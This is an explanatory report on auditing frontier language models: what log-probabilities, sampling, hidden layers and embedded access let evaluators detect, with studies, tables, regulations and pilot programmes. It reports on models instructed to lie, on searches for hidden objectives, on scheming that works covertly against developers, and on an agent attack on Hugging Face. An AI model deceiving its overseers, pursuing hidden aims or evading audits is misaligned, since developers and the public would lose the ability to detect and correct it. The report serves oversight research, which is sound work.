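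Zhu and colleagues imagined a dishonest provider that sends some share of requests to a different model, and averaged the test's power over shares from zero to 100%. For 4-bit quantization, average power ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 across three models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the similarity test. It was at least 0.86 for hidden instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, but only 0.05 for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the same as the false-alarm rate. The provider would struggle to recognize the audit because the prompts look like ordinary use and none repeats. However, the test works only on open-weight models, because the auditor needs a local copy.

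Log-probabilities make it possible to detect a changed model with far fewer tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token of output, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compared averages over ten requests because even an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time. On 290 altered versions of five open models, the method separated altered from original with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the similarity test, and used 48 tokens per comparison instead of about 49,000. It could also detect a single step of further training. They then monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers,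 returned log-probabilities.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) nearly matched this with text alone, using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Suppose a small change to the model raises the logit of one tied token by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, and an auditor would need about 630,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, and a few answers are enough. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the test reached an AUROC of 0.90 at about a thirtieth of the cost of other text-only tests.

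| Test | New requests per check | What else the auditor needs | Usable on Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 10 | Log-probabilities and earlier readings | No |
| Nearly tied tokens | 15 | Temperature near zero, a visible first token, and 250 earlier answers | No |
| Ranks among local replies | 100 | A trusted local copy that generates 10,000 replies | No |
| Similarity of sampled texts | 250 | 250 texts from a trusted copy or from earlier | Yes, against its own earlier replies |

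An auditor of Fable 5.2 can't save money by stopping replies after 50 tokens, because reasoning counts towards the limit. Anthropic warns that a low limit can leave no room for text. At 500 tokens per reply, 250 replies cost $5. The statistical power could also be lower than 77.4%, because differences in reasoning may make replies to the same prompt vary more.

A change that affects only requests about weapons might not show up in replies to ordinary prompts, so the auditor should include prompts from the original safety evaluation. A flagged difference may also have a trivial cause. The similarity test flagged one Mistral service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

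### What more samples can't recover

Sampling cannot replace string scoring for texts a model almost never writes. A substitute model can score those texts, but the result is the substitute's probability.

Sampling more answers doesn't correct for an unknown temperature either. But temperature divides every log-odds by the same number, so if it stays constant and top-p removes neither answer, the evaluator can still tell which way a change in the prompt moved the log-odds, and whether it moved them twice as far as another change did. This argument doesn't apply to a model that reasons before answering, because the temperature then also affects every token of the reasoning.

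Samples also can't show what a model would have answered after different reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing a hint while keeping the reasoning that followed it. The API for Fable 5.2 blocks this experiment. Anthropic says that if a customer edits an earlier message and sends back the reasoning that followed it, the API returns an error or, if the customer chooses, drops the reasoning.

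An evaluator could send a model the same loan application thousands of times and find that the model refuses it more often when its reasoning summary mentions the applicant's age. Thinking about age might have led to those refusals, or the model might already have been likely to refuse and mentioned age to justify it. More runs would measure the correlation more precisely but could not show which explanation is correct.

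## Which safety claims need deeper access, and which auditors have it

More samples can make up for missing probabilities in some audits but not in others. Goyal and colleagues measured this on three tasks by varying their neural-network auditors' level of access, number of queries and number of parameters.

### Fairness gaps, falsified answers and lies

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers to be audited and allowed auditors 4 to 100 queries per estimate. For auditors with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the auditor larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor can calculate a fairness gap from the model's outputs, so access to the hidden layers adds little.

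In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender could hide discrimination by answering an auditor's query about an older applicant with the decision for a younger one. Goyal and colleagues made the deception hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same certainty.

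Auditors who received only the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Some other classifier could honestly have given either answer to the same query, so a single "yes" or "no" doesn't reveal which input produced it. The logit raised the AUROC by an average of 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, by 0.05 more. The logit might have helped more if the developer had not matched its size.

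These auditors judged one response at a time, and the chance-level result shows that a single label is weak evidence. A real auditor could still catch a dishonest developer by sending the same queries from an ordinary customer account and comparing the two sets of answers, which requires only text.

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A wrong answer from a model instructed to deceive counted as a lie if the model got the statement right without that instruction. The auditors received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table gives the average AUROC.

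| What the auditor received | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to the last hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Having thirty times as many conversations did not quite make up for lacking the last hidden layer. With the reply text alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 when the audited model was Mistral to 0.91 when it was Gemma, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

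All these scores are for the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. On new kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. Auditors with full access to Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at detecting these lies. Log-probabilities gave the best results on them, and adding hidden layers made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that summarizing the log-probabilities in only eight numbers gave an auditor less opportunity to learn details specific to one kind of lie.

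The hidden layers may also have held traces of the instruction to deceive. A model that deceives on its own initiative has no such instruction, so an auditor who quoted the 0.99 would greatly overstate the chance of catching it.

The first two tasks used five-input classifiers built for the study, and the third used benchmark conversations with open models. Some of the comparisons also use the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test data, which makes every auditor look better than it is. The result for fairness gaps is the most likely to carry over to commercial models, because a difference between two approval rates is a property of any model's outputs.

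### Looking for hidden aims

Some of the most serious safety claims concern a model's objectives. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. Since the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which of the two mattered, or whether log-probabilities would have been enough. Another study they cite found that deception detectors that use a model's internals only weakly outperformed text-based ones.

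In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, lists four claims a developer must have enough evidence to be confident in: training did not reward subversion, strong tests find no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it when used inside the company, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. Log-probabilities could make some of the tests behind the second claim more precise. They are of little use for the first and third, which require training records and logs of internal use.

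Testing only the finished model is also a limitation because a company may have used the model internally for some time before releasing it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That behaviour arose much earlier in development, so an outsider with every log-probability of the released model could not have caught it either.

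### The least access for each claim

The table matches common safety claims to the least access that can support them.

| Subject | Example of a claim | Least access that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rates | The product approves older and younger applicants equally often, to within two points | Repeated answers through the public interface |
| Calibration | Less confident answers are wrong more often | Text with stated confidence, and answers marked right or wrong |
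| Calibration | The model's answer probabilities match its accuracy | Log-probabilities if it answers immediately, otherwise many samples per question |
| Small shifts | Rewording a set of questions does not move the answers, in either direction | Several independent answers to each version |
| Small shifts | A detail raised one applicant's chance of approval by two points | Log-probabilities if the model answers immediately, otherwise thousands of samples |
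| Sufficiency | A stated reason reproduces the answer more often than a random one | Text, with repeated answers as a baseline |
| Sufficiency | A stated reason keeps most of the support for a chosen answer | String scoring, or many samples if the answer is short |
| Sufficiency | The model did not need the later steps of its written reasoning | Raw reasoning that the evaluator can cut short, and prefill |
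| Rare outputs | Fewer than 0.3% of replies are harmful | About 1,000 harmless replies and a reliable grader |
| Rare outputs | Fewer than one reply in a million is harmful | About three million harmless replies |
| Model identity | The service has not changed substantially since the evaluation | A few hundred replies from before and after |
| Hidden aims | The model does not work against its developer | No known level is enough, but the evidence needs training records, checkpoints, raw reasoning and internal logs |

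Checkpoints are versions of a model that the developer saves during training. In most of these rows, an evaluator without log-probabilities can still support the claim, though sometimes at great expense. Spending more cannot solve the problem in rows where the evaluator has to choose the text that the model scores or continues.

The model identity row is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator inside a company may examine one version while customers use another. Comparing the customers' service with its own earlier replies would not reveal this, since both sets could come from the version the evaluator didn't examine. The evaluator needs replies from the examined version and permission to take them out of the company.

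### What each kind of auditor receives

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches auditors to the access they usually have. A company's own staff have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have grey-box or white-box access. Outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access. These labels are coarse, because an evaluator can have one kind of grey-box access and lack another. Someone who can read raw reasoning but not log-probabilities could check whether a model mentions an applicant's age, but could not tell how close the decision was.

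Ordinary customers get only what the public interface returns. A company could give vetted researchers more access, without handing over the weights, through a special API that answers grey-box requests. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access. Such an API would be enough for string scoring, and the company could limit it to named people and log every request.

Contracted evaluators can test a model before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints, according to *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception and offensive hacking, among other risks. But evaluators may have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they warn that rate limits may keep evaluators from getting statistically significant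 results. Collecting three million replies in a week would require about five replies a second. A short deadline therefore makes log-probabilities more valuable, at least for models that answer immediately.

In September 2026, companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

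| Assessor | Subject | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
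| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

This is much more access than any API customer gets. With the raw reasoning alone, an evaluator could compare a model's actual argument with its summary. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms of Transluce's access do not mention log-probabilities or sampling settings. Its staff can ask for more during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so a reader of the final report should be able to tell whether a missing measurement was Transluce's choice.

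Goodfire's work on model internals comes closest to white-box access, since anyone who can read the last hidden layer and the weights that follow it can calculate the logits. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. The assessor with the deepest technical access may therefore contribute least to public claims about safety.

Critics say the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the assessment's scope. Apollo had announced a team of six for four months in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Faisal's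 *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

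Working inside the company does not guarantee even black-box access to the model. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Although they could read records that customers never see, they could not run the simplest test in the table, sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the replies.

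### What the law requires

Regulators are the only auditors who can demand access instead of negotiating for it. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The article's wording is broad enough to cover log-probabilities, though it does not name them.

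Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. By their account, it doesn't specify whether appropriate access means best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They propose that these three standards correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. Under their proposal, which does not bind companies, a developer held to the state of the art would have to provide log-probabilities and control over sampling, but one held to best practice would not.

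California's SB 53 relies on disclosure by developers and does not give outside evaluators a right to test a model. Goyal and colleagues point out that even its duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which the law defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation and did not trigger the duty. New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would add audit requirements for frontier developers.

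New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. For tools that produce a score, the city's rules require binarizing the scores at the median and comparing the share of each group that scores above it. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the groups differ only slightly, this split keeps about 64% of the information about the difference between groups. The auditor already has the graded scores and could also report the difference in averages.

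### The case for deeper access and the case against

Companies also have good arguments for limiting access. They worry about trade secrets, some of which log-probabilities do reveal. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more access, accept that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out the size of a model's hidden layers. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Audits that involve training data or users' conversations raise privacy concerns too. String scoring raises a similar problem, because anyone who can score a text can test whether the model has memorized it. That could expose personal information, and a company facing a copyright claim may not want to make the test easy.

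Goyal and colleagues add that outsiders have already used ordinary APIs to extract training data, copy models and get around safeguards. The companies' fears are therefore realistic, but the argument for withholding log-probabilities from evaluators is weaker because text alone already allows much of the harm.

The argument is also much stronger for a public interface than for a named evaluator. Working out the size of a hidden layer takes many large sets of log-probabilities, while Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination test needed only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each of 9,450 prompts. A company could supply those figures under a confidentiality agreement, through an account that records every request and is closed when the audit ends. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards of this kind that other industries already use, though they concede that setting them up takes staff time.

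Their proposal has three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, which they suggest for minor updates. AL2 adds grey-box access and more information, including the deployed product's sampling settings, and is meant for models with significant jumps in capability. AL3 is white-box access, for models whose release depends on the evaluation. An evaluator at AL2 could thus avoid the problem of unknown sampling settings by choosing the settings or learning which ones the product uses.

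*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four assurance levels by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. The upper two are not yet feasible. Deeper access does not always bring higher assurance. If a company emails an auditor a file of log-probabilities, the auditor has grey-box information but must take the company's word for where it came from.

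Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, so a careful measurement of its probabilities would have applied to a retired model almost as soon as the auditor finished.

Deeper access can reduce an evaluator's independence. An outside researcher who pays for public access can publish whatever the interface returns, subject to the terms of service. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. More than 100 signatories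 of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose the nature of their access.

The experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests a compromise between auditors and developers. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates may do better to ask for free calls than for log-probabilities. A hundred answers to each of the 9,450 prompts would cost an outsider $18,900 at Fable 5.2's prices, and the developer would reveal no more about the model's workings by giving them away than by selling them. Free calls can't replace log-probabilities for string scoring, so an auditor should save the request for log-probabilities, which are harder to get, for claims that depend on them.

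### Rounded probabilities

A company could return probabilities rounded to the nearest percentage point. If rounding errors are spread evenly, their typical size is 0.01/√12, or about 0.003. An evaluator would need 30,000 sampled answers to estimate a probability near one half that precisely, so rounding loses very little information for close decisions.

Rounding probabilities to two decimal places can hide large relative changes near 0 and 1, where safety evaluators often work. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a safe answer from 0.998 to 0.996 on every question. The rate of unsafe answers has doubled, but both figures round to 1.00, and adding more questions would not reveal the change.

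Rounding the log-odds instead of the probability mostly solves this. The log-odds of the two figures are 6.2 and 5.5 to the nearest 0.1, which are easy to tell apart. A probability of one in a million would be off by at most about 5% of its value, and a probability near 0.5 by little more than 0.01.

It is less clear how much rounding would protect a company. Rounding should make a model's dimensions harder to work out, because that depends on exact relationships between many numbers. It would probably do less to stop a competitor from training a copy, because a rounded probability still holds far more information than one sampled answer. Limiting the number of queries and returning probabilities only for the answers an evaluator lists would help against both.

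### Scoring on the developer's premises

An evaluator could also send prompts and chosen answers to the developer, or bring them to the developer's offices, and get back only the scores, while the weights stay with the developer. Goodfire and the other assessors at OpenAI already work on site, so the practical obstacles seem manageable.

The harder problem is that each side has to trust the other. The developer might train on the test questions, and the evaluator might receive scores from a different model. Charnock and colleagues discuss two technical remedies. One is a secure enclave, protected hardware that can run the model on the questions without either party seeing the other's data. At present, this requires all parties to be online at the same time. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the developer prove that a particular computation produced a result without revealing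 the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the weights the developer used for the calculation. The evaluator would still have to check that customers get the same model, by running the text-based tests of model identity or looking at the company's deployment records.

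### Figures that the developer computes

The least intrusive arrangement is for the developer to measure the probabilities and publish a summary. OpenAI did something like this in November 2026, when its chief scientist published the log-perplexity of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token of a test text. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

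Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the results for 13 models on METR's behalf in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. An outsider could not have found this from decoded answers, and still cannot recompute it because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code.

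Developers sometimes support such figures with written assurances. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR before releasing GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. An assurance makes a false statement more embarrassing for the company, and perhaps legally risky, but it gives the evaluator nothing to test.

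Spot checks would be stronger. Suppose a developer submits the probability of "yes" for each of Tamkin and colleagues' 9,450 prompts, and the auditor then picks prompts at random and watches the developer run them again. If 5% of the submitted figures were false, 59 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 1% were false, the same chance would require about 300 checks. False figures on 1% of the prompts could move the average probability by at most 0.01, so 300 clean checks would rule out any larger distortion with 95% confidence. The developer has to submit all the figures before learning which ones the auditor will check, and the auditor has to allow for small differences between runs.

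The guarantee is weaker for log-odds because a developer can make a single false figure as large as it likes, while a probability can be wrong by no more than 1. The auditor should therefore ask for the probabilities and convert them to log-odds itself.

An auditor who cannot visit could use the public interface for a rougher check. Sampling one answer from Fable 5.2 to each of the 9,450 prompts would cost about $189, at 500 tokens per answer. The share of "yes" answers should match the average of the submitted probabilities, with a standard error of at most 0.005. This check would almost certainly catch a developer who had misstated the average by 0.02. False figures for older and younger applicants could cancel out in that average, so the auditor should compare each group separately.

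If a model reasons before answering, the developer would also have to sample many answers, because a single run would not give it these probabilities. It could do this at its own expense, using the product's exact settings. The auditor would then check the developer's large sample against a small one of its own, much as a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against a selection of receipts.
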